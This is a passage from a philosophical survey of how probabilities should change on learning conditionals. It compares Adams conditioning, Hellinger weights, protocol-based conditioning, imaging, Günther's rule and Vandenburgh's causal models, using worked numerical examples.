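Q(A∧B) = α + (1 − α)·P(A∧B)

and then minimises relative entropy. Since A∧B is an ordinary proposition, the result is Jeffrey conditioning, and any other f-divergence would give the same answer. The probability of A always rises, to α + (1 − α)·P(A), and so does the probability of B given A. In the ski trip story, Harry becomes more confident that Sue passed once α is above a low threshold, and his confidence increases with α.

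The proposal came out before Günther and Trpin's critique and does not solve the problems they raise. Bob still becomes more confident of sunshine, and Sarah does worse than before. With α at 0.5, her probability for rain rises from 0.30 to 0.65 because Marian told her what would happen if it rained, and she still gives sundowners a 21% chance if it rains. She could become certain that rain rules them out only by setting α to 1, which would also make her certain of rain. Hartmann and Hahn justify the rise by saying that a conditional has something to do with A and B occurring together, so hearing one should make us more confident of A. That is plausible for some remarks, but Marian was only warning Sarah about a possibility.

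### Weights for reluctance

Douven and Romeijn give up the search for a single measure. They use the Hellinger distance but attach a weight to each possibility, and minimise the sum of

weight(w) · (√P(w) − √Q(w))².

A high weight on a probability means that the agent is reluctant to change it. Equal weights give the ordinary Hellinger rule, and an infinite weight on ¬A gives Adams conditioning.

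One of their numerical examples fits a version of the jeweller story in which Kate is fairly sure that Henry was the robber but doubts that he shot anyone. She learns that if he was the robber, the odds are 3 to 1 that he was also the gunman. Because she is reluctant to change her mind about the shooting, both possibilities in which he is the gunman have a weight of 5.

| | Weight | Before | After |
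|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed and shot him | 5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Robbed him only | 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Shot him only | 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Her probability that Henry was the robber falls from 0.80 to 0.28, while her probability that he was the gunman rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Equal weights would have given about 0.71 and 0.68, and weights of 100 instead of 5 would have given about 0.13 and 0.20. Kate can therefore use the rule to reach almost any compromise between the two beliefs, but she has to know which one she wants before she can choose the weights. Eva and colleagues call this context-dependence unprincipled and too vague.

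The weights also disturb the agreement about plain facts that made f-divergences attractive. Suppose the butler, the gardener and the cook are equally likely to be the murderer, and you learn that the cook has an alibi. If you give the gardener a weight of 5 and the butler 1, the rule makes the butler guilty with probability 0.63 and the gardener with probability 0.37, although the alibi has nothing to do with either of them. You can prevent this by giving the two equal weights, but then the weights have to depend on what you have learned as well as on how firmly you held your old beliefs.

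## Conditioning on the fact that the message was sent

Judy has learned that the duty officer sent her the message, M. Unlike the odds he reported, this fact is true in some possibilities and false in others, so she can condition on it if her space of possibilities covers what he might have said as well as where she might be. She needs no new update rule, but she must know how likely he was to send M for each part of the map she might be in.

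Suppose he would send M with probability 0.3 if she is in the Red Headquarters area and 0.1 if she is in the Red Second Company area. These figures are in the ratio 3 to 1, so conditioning on M makes Q(H|R) equal to 3/4, as he said. Their average, 0.2, is the probability of M given Red. Her new probability for Blue depends on how likely he was to send M if she was in Blue territory.

| Probability of M given Blue | Q(R∧H) | Q(R∧¬H) | Q(Blue) |
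|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.667 |

If the message is equally likely to be sent in Red and in Blue, the probability of Red stays at 1/2. If it is twice as likely in Blue, the probability of Red falls to 1/3. This second case could happen if lookouts spot half of the patrols that stray into Red territory. The officer would tell those patrols where they are, so he would send the conditional message half as often to patrols in Red as to patrols in Blue.

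The earlier rules are correct under different protocols. A protocol specifies what the speaker would say in which circumstances. The Independence assumption of Adams conditioning, that the probability of A stays the same, holds exactly when M is as likely given A as given ¬A. Rigidity holds when the probability of M is constant within each of A∧B, A∧¬B and ¬A. Conditioning on the material conditional is correct when the speaker never sends M if A∧¬B is true and is equally likely to send it in every other possibility.

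### Grove and Halpern's solution

Van Fraassen treated the message as a constraint that Judy's new beliefs must satisfy. Grove and Halpern treat it as a true report of what headquarters believes, namely that the probability of H given R is some number q. They then make five assumptions:

1. Headquarters has a probability for each of the four quadrants. Judy doesn't know these probabilities, so every possible set of four is a possibility in her larger space.
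2. Before the message, she spreads her belief uniformly over these sets.
3. Headquarters always reports its value of q, truthfully, and never reports anything else.
4. Any exact value of q has probability 0, so she takes the report to be correct to within a tiny margin.
5. She trusts headquarters, in the sense that her own probability for being in a region is the average of the probabilities headquarters might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

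The second assumption makes headquarters' probability for Blue independent of q. The chance that this probability is below p is (3 − 2p)p², the chance that q is below x is x, and the chance of both is the product of the two. So Judy learns nothing about headquarters' probability for Blue when she learns q. Its expected value is still 1/2, and by the fifth assumption Judy's own probability for Blue is also 1/2, whatever q is.

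A different prior can break this independence. Suppose Judy thinks there is an even chance that a lookout has seen something. If one has, headquarters gives Red a probability of 0.8 and favours one of Red's two areas by 3 to 1. If not, headquarters gives Red a probability of 0.2 and has no view about the two areas. As before, Judy's probability for Red starts at 1/2 and she trusts headquarters completely. But she can now infer from a report of 3 to 1 that a lookout has seen something, so her probability for Red rises to 0.8. Grove and Halpern admit that they could have chosen a different larger space, and that even "uniform" has no unique meaning here, because it depends on which quantities one uses to describe headquarters' beliefs.

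Their model helps to explain the dispute about what happens when q is 1. In that case, they take the officer to mean that the probability of ¬H given R is at most some tiny ε, and Blue's probability stays at 1/2. Van Fraassen took such a message to exclude R∧¬H. McCutcheon shows that if the message instead means that headquarters' probability for R∧¬H is at most ε, the same prior gives Blue a probability that approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks to 0. The answers differ because R∧¬H can be improbable just because Red is improbable. If headquarters gives Red probability r, the chance that its probability for R∧¬H is at most ε is ε/r, which is twice as high when r is 0.4 as when r is 0.8. Learning that R∧¬H is this improbable is therefore evidence that r is low. The two conditions coincide when ε is 0, but Judy's answer depends on which one she uses to approach that limit.

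### When it is safe to ignore the protocol

Grünwald and Halpern call Judy's four quadrants the naive space. The sophisticated space pairs each quadrant with each message headquarters might send her there. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is correct but laborious, so they ask when conditioning on a message's content in the naive space gives the same result.

Someone who receives a message can update on its content alone if the message is equally likely in every possibility that it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. Conditioning on having received the message multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability of receiving the message if that possibility is true. If that factor is the same for all the remaining possibilities, it cancels when their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

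They illustrate how the condition can fail with a puzzle about three prisoners, which has the same structure as the murder with three suspects. The detective's remark, "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", rules out the cook. If the detective had set out to check the cook's alibi and would have reported the result either way, he was equally likely to make the remark whether the butler or the gardener did it. The condition then holds, and the probability that the butler is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

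Suppose instead that the detective had promised to clear either the gardener or the cook, without saying anything about the butler's alibi. If the gardener did it, he had to clear the cook. If the butler did it, he could clear either of the others, and picked one at random. He was therefore half as likely to make this remark if the butler did it as if the gardener did, so the probability that the butler is guilty stays at 1/3, and the probability of the antecedent, that the butler didn't do it, stays at 2/3. Conditioning on the material conditional is correct under the first protocol and Adams conditioning is correct under the second, although the detective's words are the same.

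Coarsening at random holds automatically only if no two possible messages can be true together. When there are just two messages and they overlap, it cannot hold for both unless the hearer was already certain whether both are true. The material conditionals R⊃H and R⊃¬H overlap, since both are true throughout Blue territory. Coarsening at random holds when the speaker picks a question without regard to the facts and then answers it truthfully, as the detective did when he checked the cook's alibi.

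### Headquarters as an expert

McCutcheon agrees that Judy should treat headquarters as an expert and average the probabilities it might assign, but he rejects both the protocol and the prior that Grove and Halpern chose. The officer's message also implied that he hadn't ruled out Blue. Suppose Judy heard only the odds and then asked whether he had ruled out Blue. If she thought he might say yes, which would lower her probability for Blue to 0, then hearing him say no must raise it. So if the odds alone leave her probability for Blue at 1/2, the officer's actual message should raise it above 1/2.

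He objects to the uniform prior mainly because it is unrealistic. It makes headquarters over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001. Yet headquarters would give Blue less than 0.001 whenever it had nearly conclusive evidence for Red. He also considers a more flexible family of priors, the Dirichlet distributions, in which one parameter can represent how much headquarters knows. But he sees no reason why Judy's expectations should take that form. Changing this parameter wouldn't affect her answer anyway, because every Dirichlet distribution makes the probability of Blue independent of how Red is divided.

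McCutcheon also points to an effect he calls regression to the mean. Suppose two equally good poker players are left in a tournament, one with 98% of the chips. If you leave the table and return to find both still playing, you should give the player with fewer chips more than a 2% chance of winning, because she was the one in danger of elimination. Similarly, evidence can usually rule out a small region more easily than a large one. If Judy learns only that headquarters hasn't ruled out Blue or either of the Red areas, this favors the smaller Red areas, so her probability for Blue should fall slightly below 1/2. If she learns that headquarters has ruled out the Red Second Company area but neither of the others, her probability for Blue should rise above 1/2 but not quite to 2/3.

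To get figures for other reports, he simulates the changing beliefs of headquarters as a poker game with four players, one for each quadrant. Each starts with $250, and chance decides who wins each small stake. A player's share of the money represents the probability of that player's quadrant, which headquarters has ruled out if the player runs out of money. Longer games represent more evidence. The table gives Judy's probability for Blue, provided that headquarters hasn't ruled it out.

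| Reported probability of H given R | Up to 75,000 hands | Up to 250,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.527 | 0.492 |
| At least 0.999 but below 1 | 0.628 | 0.597 |
| 1 | 0.664 | 0.653 |

For the original message, the shorter games give Blue a probability close to the 0.533 from minimum relative entropy, but the longer ones give it a probability below 1/2. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution, because nothing in the story determines how much evidence Judy should expect headquarters to have.

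When a conditional comes without a story, he recommends averaging over the stories that might explain it. For example, someone might tell you, "If Romeo seduces Helena, they'll be married." Perhaps Romeo is too honourable to seduce a woman he wouldn't marry, which makes a seduction less likely. Or perhaps Helena's father would force them to marry, which leaves the probability of a seduction unchanged. If you don't know which is true, averaging over the two lowers that probability by an intermediate amount.

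### Inferring what the speaker believes

Grusdt and colleagues derive the probabilities of messages from a theory of conversation. Their listener is unsure what the speaker believes, so each possibility in the listener's larger space consists of degrees of belief the speaker might have about A and B, and a causal relation between A and B. In their simulations, a speaker can assert B if she gives it a probability of at least 0.9, and A→B if her probability for B given A is at least 0.9. She tends to choose the more informative of the sentences she can assert.

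In the worked example, a speaker says, "If Alex comes to the party, Chris comes too." She may think that Alex and Chris each go to 90% of parties, independently of one another, or that they usually go together and each is only 65% likely to come. She could assert the conditional in either case, but she could say outright that Chris is coming only in the first. The model therefore gives a probability of 3/11 that she chooses the conditional in the first case and 3/5 in the second. If the listener thought the two cases equally likely beforehand, he now gives the second a probability of 11/16. He has inferred a connection between Alex and Chris, though the rule for asserting conditionals doesn't require one.

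This inference explains how Harry gets from Tom's words to a link between the exam and the ski trip, which the earlier treatment of Douven's stories left unexplained. In the model, Tom thinks either that Sue will go skiing if and only if she passed the exam, or that she is 91% likely to go regardless. If he thought the latter, he would probably have just said that she was going. The model therefore gives the first possibility a probability of 5/6.

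Harry's probability that Sue passed is still 0.2 at this stage, because it is 0.2 in both cases. It rises only when he takes the ski outfit into account. In the model, she would buy one only if she was going skiing. In the linked case she must then have passed, and in the other her chance of having passed is still 0.2, so the weighted average is 5/6 + 0.2/6, or about 0.87. This calculation keeps the weight of the linked case at 5/6. If Harry treated the two cases as hypotheses about Sue, the outfit would lower the probability of the linked case, because a trip was much less likely beforehand in that case. Correcting for this gives about 0.62, still a large increase from 0.2.

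Betty infers a link between Kevin's test and a garden party in the same way. The digging is evidence against a party, so the probability that Kevin passed falls. Sarah starts out 85% confident that rain makes no difference and that she and Marian will have their drinks, so Marian's remark, which had a probability of only about 0.08 in the model, surprises her. She explains it by supposing that something unmentioned, such as a wedding, connects rain with the loss of their drinks. The probability of rain is 0.5 in every case in the model, and Sarah observes nothing else that bears on it, so it stays at 0.5.

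In these three calculations, the conditional alone never changes the probability of the antecedent, because Grusdt and colleagues give the antecedent the same probability in every belief state they consider. That is reasonable for these stories, but it is an assumption about what Tom, Betty's mother and Marian might believe, and it doesn't follow from the theory of conversation.

### Sources that may be wrong

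These listeners adopt whatever they think the speaker believes. Hartmann and Hahn (2020), in *A New Approach to Testimonial Conditionals*, consider sources that the hearer only partly trusts. She gives the source a reliability r between 0 and 1. If r is 1, she conditions on the material conditional, and if r is 0, she ignores the remark. In between, she takes a weighted average:

Q(X) = r·P(X|A⊃B) + (1 − r)·P(X).

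This makes the antecedent less likely for any r above 0. However, *Conditionals and Testimony* (Hahn 2020) found experimentally that it typically becomes more likely. Hartmann and Hahn therefore add a second effect. Suppose a friend says, unprompted, "If there is an earthquake, there will be a considerable amount of air pollution in the area." You may wonder why she brought up earthquakes, and become less sure that things are normal.

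In an example with figures from one of their plots, you start out 90% sure that things are normal. You give the antecedent a probability of 0.05 if they are and 0.8 if they are not, so its overall probability is 0.125. If the remark lowers your confidence that things are normal to 40%, Jeffrey conditioning raises the antecedent's probability to 0.50. You then update on the conditional itself while keeping that confidence at 40%. If B previously had a probability of 0.6 given A, this lowers the antecedent's probability to about 0.44. If r is 1/2, averaging this with the original 0.125 gives a final probability of 0.28.

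The model shows how a remark can make its antecedent more likely even though the remark's content counts against that antecedent. But you have to supply the drop from 90% to 40% yourself, and r stays fixed however implausible the remark is. Someone who conditioned on the fact that her friend made the remark would calculate both the drop and r. She would consider how often friends mention earthquakes when things are normal, and she would trust a source less for saying something improbable.

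### Which changes of belief conditioning can produce

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that, when there are finitely many possibilities, conditioning in some larger space can turn a probability distribution P into Q if and only if Q gives probability 0 to everything that had probability 0 under P. This condition restricts a single change of belief very little. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) explains and extends the theorem.

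To see why, suppose the probability of a message in each possibility w is proportional to Q(w)/P(w). Conditioning on that message multiplies P(w) by this ratio, which yields Q(w). Judy could even reach the answer given by minimum relative entropy this way. So conditioning on a message can produce any single answer to her problem, unless that answer gives positive probability to something she had ruled out.

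Huttegger proves a stronger requirement on the whole set of belief states a person might end up in. Conditioning on the members of a partition, such as a list of possible messages, can produce these states if and only if her present beliefs are a weighted average of them. The condition is necessary by the law of total probability, where the weights are the probabilities of the messages. It is sufficient because, given such weights, we can build the larger space by assigning each pair (w, i) of a possibility and a message the probability weight(i)·Qᵢ(w), where Qᵢ is the belief state after message i.

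If Judy knows that the officer will report odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, minimum relative entropy fails this test, because both reports raise the probability of Blue above 1/2. Adams conditioning passes, with a weight of 1/2 on each report. Conditioning on the material conditional fails if the only possible messages are R⊃H and R⊃¬H, because both raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. It passes if the officer might also say that Judy is not in Blue territory, with weights of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 on the three messages.

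Huttegger stresses that passing is necessary for rational learning but not sufficient. The theorem guarantees only that suitable propositions exist in some mathematical space, and they need not correspond to anything the person could have heard or seen.

### Whether the problem has only moved

One could object that this strategy replaces the question of what Judy should believe with the equally hard question of how likely the officer was to send M if she was in Blue territory. The Diaconis–Zabell theorem supports this objection, since a suitable choice of that likelihood can give Blue any probability between 0 and 1. The problem is worse because, as Grünwald and Halpern point out, Judy would almost certainly not have had the larger space in mind before she radioed headquarters, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the reply. She therefore has to choose her "prior"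 probability for M when she can already see which answer each choice will give. Yablo's complaint about just-so stories applies here too.

However, the other rules also make assumptions about how likely the message was. Keeping Blue at 1/2 in effect treats M as equally likely in Red and Blue, and raising it to 0.533 treats M as slightly more likely in Blue. Asking about the message makes this assumption explicit, and hearers often have evidence about it. Marian was equally likely to bring back her news about the hotel whether or not it will rain, so the chance of rain stays at 0.30. The friend who checked the hotel's list of rainy evenings could make her remark whenever last night was not on it. Last night was certain to be missing from the list if it was dry and 10% likely to be missing if it rained, so the chance of rain falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. No rule that uses only Sarah's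 prior probabilities and the new value of Q(B|A) can give both answers.

Judy herself has much less evidence. She knows that the officer heard her account of the patrol's movements and that he hadn't ruled out Blue, but not how headquarters tracks its patrols or what else he might have told her. Grove and Halpern accept that the search for a suitable larger space may be inconclusive, and suggest that we may then not understand the information well enough to update on it. In that case, Huisman's proposal to adopt a range of probabilities for Blue seems reasonable, and the range should be wider the less sure Judy is about the officer's protocol.

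## Similar worlds and causal models as guides to the update

Unlike Judy, Sarah knows something about the causal relations between the events. She knows that rain could stop her and Marian from having their drinks, but that the drinks could not affect the weather. Some philosophers want to put such knowledge directly into the update rule. They supplement the hearer's probabilities with something further, such as an ordering of worlds by similarity or a causal model, and use it to determine how those probabilities change when she learns a conditional.

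### Imaging

Conditioning on a fact spreads the probability of the excluded worlds over all the remaining worlds, in proportion to their prior probabilities. Imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976, instead moves the probability of each excluded world to the remaining world most similar to it.

An example adapted from Eva and Hartmann's *The Logic of Partial Supposition* shows the difference. Alice wonders whether a barometer reads low and whether a storm is coming. Suppose that each world with a high reading has the same weather as the most similar world with a low reading.

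| | Before | Conditioning on a low reading | Imaging on a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading, storm | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Low reading, no storm | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| High reading, storm | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| High reading, no storm | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on the low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.20 to 0.80, because low readings usually accompany storms. Imaging leaves it at 0.20. According to Eva and Hartmann, most philosophers use conditioning to model what Alice should think when she learns that the reading is low, and imaging to model what she should think if she supposes that a "local miracle" made it low, as if someone had reached in and moved the needle.

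Imaging also fits Stalnaker's truth conditions, since Lewis proved that the probability of the Stalnaker conditional A→B equals the probability of B after imaging on A. In the example, "If the reading is low, there will be a storm" is true in both storm worlds and false in the other two, so its probability is 0.20.

Imaging seems a strange rule for learning anything if it models what would follow from a miracle. Günther answers that someone who learns a conditional learns what is true under a supposition. Sarah might image on rain to find out what would happen if it rained. But Günther has her image on the whole conditional, and she isn't merely supposing that Marian is right, so the answer helps less than it seems to.

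### Günther's rule

Igor Douven had already considered and rejected imaging on Stalnaker's conditional. Günther reports that Douven objected in *Learning Conditional Information* (2012) that this method "makes no predictions at all" about the three stories, because nothing in Stalnaker's theory determines which worlds are most similar. Marian's conditional excludes the world with rain and drinks, to which Sarah had given 0.27. If the most similar world to the excluded one is rainy without drinks, the chance of rain stays at 0.30. If it is the dry world, the chance of rain falls to 0.03. If the rainy world most similar to the dry one is a world with drinks, Marian's conditional is false in the dry world too, so all the probability moves to the only world left and Sarah becomes certain of rain.

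Günther removes this freedom with the following procedure:

1. Include one world for each combination of the relevant facts.
2. Interpret the sentence as Stalnaker's conditional, and adjust the similarity order so that the conditional is true in as many worlds as possible. If only A and B are relevant, this excludes just the world where A is true and B is false, as conditioning on A⊃B does.
3. If it is still unclear which remaining world is most similar to an excluded one, choose a world where A and B are both true. Günther calls this the default assumption.
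4. Image on the conditional, together with any plain facts learned.

Günther defends the default assumption by arguing that a change of belief should be no bigger than the information requires. When only A and B are relevant, the assumption is equivalent to keeping the probability of A fixed, so Sarah's chance of rain stays at 0.30. Günther adds that having drinks has no effect on the weather, so a world with different weather is a bigger departure than a world with different plans.

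For non-strict conditionals, Günther generalises the operation to Jeffrey imaging. If the reported probability of B given A is k, a share k of each world's probability moves to the most similar world where A→B is true, and the remaining 1 − k moves to the most similar world where A→¬B is true. With k = 3/4, this gives the intuitive answer for Judy, that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. It does so only because Günther uses two similarity orders, one that makes R→H true throughout Blue territory and another that makes R→¬H true there. No world could make both conditionals true on a single order.

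Stalnaker's conditional matters here because its negation is another conditional, whereas the negation of the material conditional R⊃H is R∧¬H. Using the material conditional would therefore put a quarter of Judy's total probability on that one quadrant, making the probability of H given R 0.6 instead of 0.75.

### The ski trip under imaging

Günther claims that the method gives the right results for Douven's three stories and for Judy. In the ski trip story, Harry images on Tom's conditional together with the fact that Sue bought an outfit. Suppose, as in one of the earlier versions, that he initially sees no connection between the exam and a trip.

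| | Before | After imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, trip, outfit | 0.016 | 0.929 |
| Passed, no trip, outfit | 0.002 | 0 |
| Failed, trip, outfit | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Failed, no trip, outfit | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Passed, no outfit | 0.182 | 0 |
| Failed, no outfit | 0.729 | 0 |

The probability that Sue passed rises from 0.20 to 0.93, which is the right direction, but the whole increase comes from the last row, the worlds where she failed and bought nothing. The default assumption counts these worlds as most similar to the one where she passed, is going skiing and bought an outfit. Yet most of their probability belongs to the world where she also isn't going skiing, which differs from that one in all three respects. It differs only in the outfit from the world where she failed, isn't going skiing and bought an outfit.

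If the probability of the worlds where Sue failed moves instead to the closest worlds where she also failed, the probability that she passed stays at 0.20. Günther's own remark about drinks and weather supports this similarity ordering, since buying ski clothes can't change an exam result.

The same treatment would let an irrelevant fact change Sarah's belief about the weather. Suppose Marian also mentions that the hotel has repainted its lobby, which Sarah had thought 50% likely whatever the weather. If Sarah handles the lobby as Harry handles the outfit, the probability of every world with the old paint moves to the world with rain, no drinks and new paint. Her probability of rain then rises from 0.30 to 0.65.

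Günther's treatment of Betty's case gives too strong a conclusion. He has her image on her mother's conditional, on the fact that the neighbours are digging, and on a further conditional that they won't hold a party if they are digging. Only one world satisfies all three, so she becomes certain that Kevin failed. Günther suggests treating the conditionals as uncertain, which would leave some probability that he passed.

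Günther and Trpin acknowledge that the method is not Bayesian, because it can give different results from conditioning even for plain facts. Harry's case depends on this difference. If he had conditioned on the outfit when he saw it and imaged only on Tom's remark, his probability for a pass would still be 0.20.

Jeffrey imaging has a further problem with plain facts. Suppose you think it 30% likely that Ann and Bob will both come to dinner, 60% likely that only Bob will and 10% likely that neither will. Your probability that both will come then rises to 35%. If the most similar world in which they don't both come is one where only Ann does, Jeffrey imaging lowers your probability that Bob will come from 90% to 74%, because it moves probability out of the "both" world as well as into it. Eva and Hartmann prove that failures of this kind also occur on versions of imaging that divide a world's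 probability among several others. Their proof concerns supposition, but the result seems at least as bad for a theory of learning.

### Where the similarity order comes from

A medical example in Vandenburgh's *Conditional learning through causal models* (2020) shows why the default assumption fails for some simple conditionals. A patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, which the test always detects, and a 10% chance of being healthy but testing positive. You then learn, "If the test comes back positive, the disease is present." You seem to have learned that the test gives no false positives, which should make a positive result less likely and leave the probability of disease unchanged.

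| | Before | Default assumption | Conditioning on the material conditional | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The default assumption, like Adams conditioning, doubles the probability of disease just because the test is more accurate than you thought. Imaging can still give the last column if the healthy patient with a positive result is most similar to the healthy patient with a negative one. But the reason to choose that order is that the disease causes the result. Vandenburgh therefore argues that imaging gives the right answers only if the similarity order already respects the causal structure, in which case the causal structure explains the answers.

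Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, make a related point about supposition. If imaging may divide a world's probability in any way, it can turn any distribution into any other. The result is Q, for example, if a share Q(w) of every world's probability goes to each world w. They propose to derive the shares from a causal model by removing the influences on the supposed event and then making the event true. In their example, supposing that a fire alarm goes off in this way raises the probability of an evacuation from 16% to 98% but leaves the probability of a fire at 0.5%, whereas conditioning on the alarm would raise the probability of a fire to 3.2%. They suspect that Günther's rule has counterexamples too, but leave the search for them to later work.

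### Vandenburgh's causal rule

Vandenburgh represents a person's beliefs by a causal model with probabilities. The model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes and certain background factors. These factors are independent of one another, and a world is one way of setting them all. A conditional is true in a world if every minimal change to the background factors that would make A true also makes B true. The hearer updates in two steps:

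1. If her model treats A and B as independent, she replaces it with one in which they depend on each other in the right way. The probabilities of the background factors stay the same.
2. She finds the largest set of worlds in which the conditional is true, leaving out worlds where it is true only because B is, and conditions on that set.

In Vandenburgh's version of the sundowners story, Sarah at first treats rain and drinks as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5. After Marian's remark, she adopts a new equation under which the sisters have drinks if and only if it stays dry and everything else they need is in place. The chance of rain stays at 0.5, while the chance of drinks falls to 0.25. Rain always prevents drinks in the new model, so the second step excludes nothing.

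The medical example needs only the second step, because you already knew that the disease causes positive results. By your equation, the test is positive if and only if the patient has the disease or a background factor F produces a false positive. As long as F is possible, a healthy patient's test could become positive without the patient becoming ill, so the conditional is false in every healthy world. You therefore exclude the worlds with F. Since F is independent of the disease, the probability of disease stays at 0.10, and the probability of a positive result falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If you kept the worlds with both the disease and F, the probability of disease would rise to 0.11, as it does when you condition on the material conditional. Vandenburgh therefore leaves out worlds where the conditional is true only because B is.

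The second step amounts to conditioning on the plain fact that F is absent. This resembles the defence of the material conditional in which Sarah conditioned on a hidden obstacle. The causal model adds a reason for choosing this fact and for treating it as independent of the disease.

On this account, learning "If A, then B" leaves the probability of A unchanged when A causes B, and lowers it when B causes A or when the two share a cause. For example, "If Susan is out of the office next week, she needs someone to watch her cat" suggests that only a trip is likely to keep her from the office. A week off at home becomes less likely, and so does her being out of the office.

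For the ski trip, Harry first adopts an equation on which Sue goes skiing if she passed or if there is another reason for a trip. He then reconsiders the outfit using this model. With the earlier figures, his probability that she passed rises from 0.20 to about 0.69, as it did when he inferred that her father had promised a trip. The order matters because, in Vandenburgh's simplified version, where Harry becomes certain of the trip itself, he would learn nothing from Tom's conditional if he took the trip for granted first. Harry therefore has to reinterpret old evidence, as he does in the story.

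The rule gives little guidance on how to choose the new model. When Sarah treats rain and drinks as independent, nothing in her original model indicates that rain would prevent drinks rather than the reverse. Vandenburgh offers some clues from grammar. A consequent with "will" often describes an effect of the antecedent, and a consequent about an earlier time often describes its cause. The rule also doesn't cover non-strict conditionals. If you learn that the probability of disease given a positive test is 95%, the reason could be fewer false positives, fewer false negatives or a more common disease, and you can't tell which from the sentence.

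### Conditionals as tests of a hypothesis

In *Learning as Hypothesis Testing* (2021), Vandenburgh treats a whole probability distribution as a hypothesis. A conditional "if A, then B" is true on a hypothesis if B is true in every possibility where A is true. Someone who learns a conditional that is false on her present hypothesis has to look for another hypothesis, and if several fit, she weighs them by plausibility.

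Suppose you believe that a die about to be rolled is fair, and you learn, "If the die lands odd, it will land 3." Conditioning on the material conditional gives 2, 3, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each. Vandenburgh objects that no six-sided die could produce these probabilities, which is true unless the die is loaded. The die might instead have a 3 in place of the 1 and the 5, which leaves the probability of an odd number at 1/2, or a 3 on every side, which raises it to 1. If you consider only these two hypotheses and think the first is nine times as likely as the second, your new probability for an odd number is 0.55.

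You would reason differently if your friend had already rolled the die, looked at it and said, "If it landed odd, it landed 3." That remark would give you no reason to doubt that the die is fair. So the choice of hypothesis depends on whether the conditional is about the die or only about this roll.

Unlike the causal rule, this approach covers reported probabilities. Judy might explain the officer's odds by supposing that her patrol couldn't have landed in part of the map. Given the odds, that part is probably in the Red Second Company area, so Red becomes less likely. Or she might suppose that the pilot was aiming at a particular spot. A target in the Red Headquarters area would make Red more likely, and one in the neighbouring Blue area would make it less likely. Vandenburgh accepts that such problems can lack a definite answer when the hearer knows too little to choose between hypotheses.

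### Explanation

In Douven's own proposal, as Günther summarises it, a hearer who learns a conditional considers whether its antecedent has become a better or worse explanation. She raises the antecedent's probability if it has become a better one and lowers it if it has become a worse one. If it is as good an explanation as before, she uses Adams conditioning.

This fits the stories. Sue's passing the exam explains the ski outfit only after Tom has spoken. Betty would now expect a party if Kevin had passed, so his passing fits badly with the digging. Rain tomorrow explains nothing Sarah already believes, before or after Marian's remark.

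The proposal determines only the direction of the change. Douven gives no measure of how good an explanation is and no formula for turning an improvement into a new probability, so Harry could move from 0.20 to 0.21 or to 0.90. It is also unclear what he should do if the antecedent comes to explain one of his beliefs better and another worse.

Günther tries to make the idea precise by reading "if A, then B" causally, as the claim that A→B and ¬A→¬B are both true. If Harry reads both Tom's remark and the link between trip and outfit this way, only one of the eight possible worlds is left. He then becomes certain that Sue passed, unless he treats the causal claims as uncertain.

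A Bayesian could instead say that passing becomes a better explanation of the outfit when the outfit becomes more likely given passing, relative to failing. Harry can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much to change his belief, as he did above to reach 0.69. On this interpretation, however, the proposal is just to reconsider old evidence under a new causal model. If Douven means something more by explanation, the proposal still needs a measure of it.

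The medical example is a problem on either interpretation. A positive result is an effect of the disease and explains nothing you already believe, before or after you learn the conditional. Douven's rule would therefore use Adams conditioning, which doubles the probability of disease.

### Choosing the structure to fit the answer

All these proposals raise the suspicion that philosophers choose the extra structure to get the answer they already want. The suspicion is strongest for Günther's similarity orders. The default assumption is equivalent to the intuitive answer about Sarah, and it gives the intuitive answer about Harry only by matching worlds that have little in common. Günther says one should judge the assumption by its predictions in particular cases, and encourages readers to look for counterexamples.

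This objection applies less to causal models. Before Marian says anything, Sarah knows that hotels don't affect the weather, and a doctor can establish that a disease causes positive results without asking what anyone should conclude from a conditional. Vandenburgh's account also predicts that the two cases will differ, whereas Adams conditioning treats them alike.

But the causal relation between A and B isn't always enough to determine the update. In both Marian's remark and the remark by the friend who had checked the Westcliff's list of rainy evenings, the antecedent describes a possible cause of what the consequent describes. Vandenburgh's rule would therefore keep the chance of rain at 0.30 after the friend's remark, although it should fall. A larger causal model that included the list and the friend's remark could give the right answer, but Sarah would then condition on the remark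 and need no special rule for conditionals.

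## Conditionals with finer truth conditions

If a conditional were true or false in every possibility, as a plain fact is, a hearer could condition on it without a special rule. Hájek's die example showed that there are too few ordinary worlds for this if the probability of A→B is to equal P(B|A). One response is to divide each world into finer possibilities that share the same facts but differ in which conditionals are true. Another is to keep the worlds and add a third truth value. Both give A→B the right probability, but they differ on what happens to the probability of A when someone learns A→B.

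### Sequences of worlds

Goldstein and Santorio's paths come from van Fraassen, who introduced sequences of worlds in 1976. As before, the first world represents how things are, and A→B is true if the first A-world in the sequence is a B-world. Van Fraassen's sequences are infinite and can repeat worlds, but if there are only finitely many worlds, sequences that list each world once give simple conditionals the same probabilities. The approach has become increasingly popular. Dorr and Mandelkern (2025) show in *The Logic of Sequences* that its logic is Stalnaker's with two further axioms.

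To extend P to sequences, McNamara imagines drawing the worlds from an urn one at a time without putting any back:

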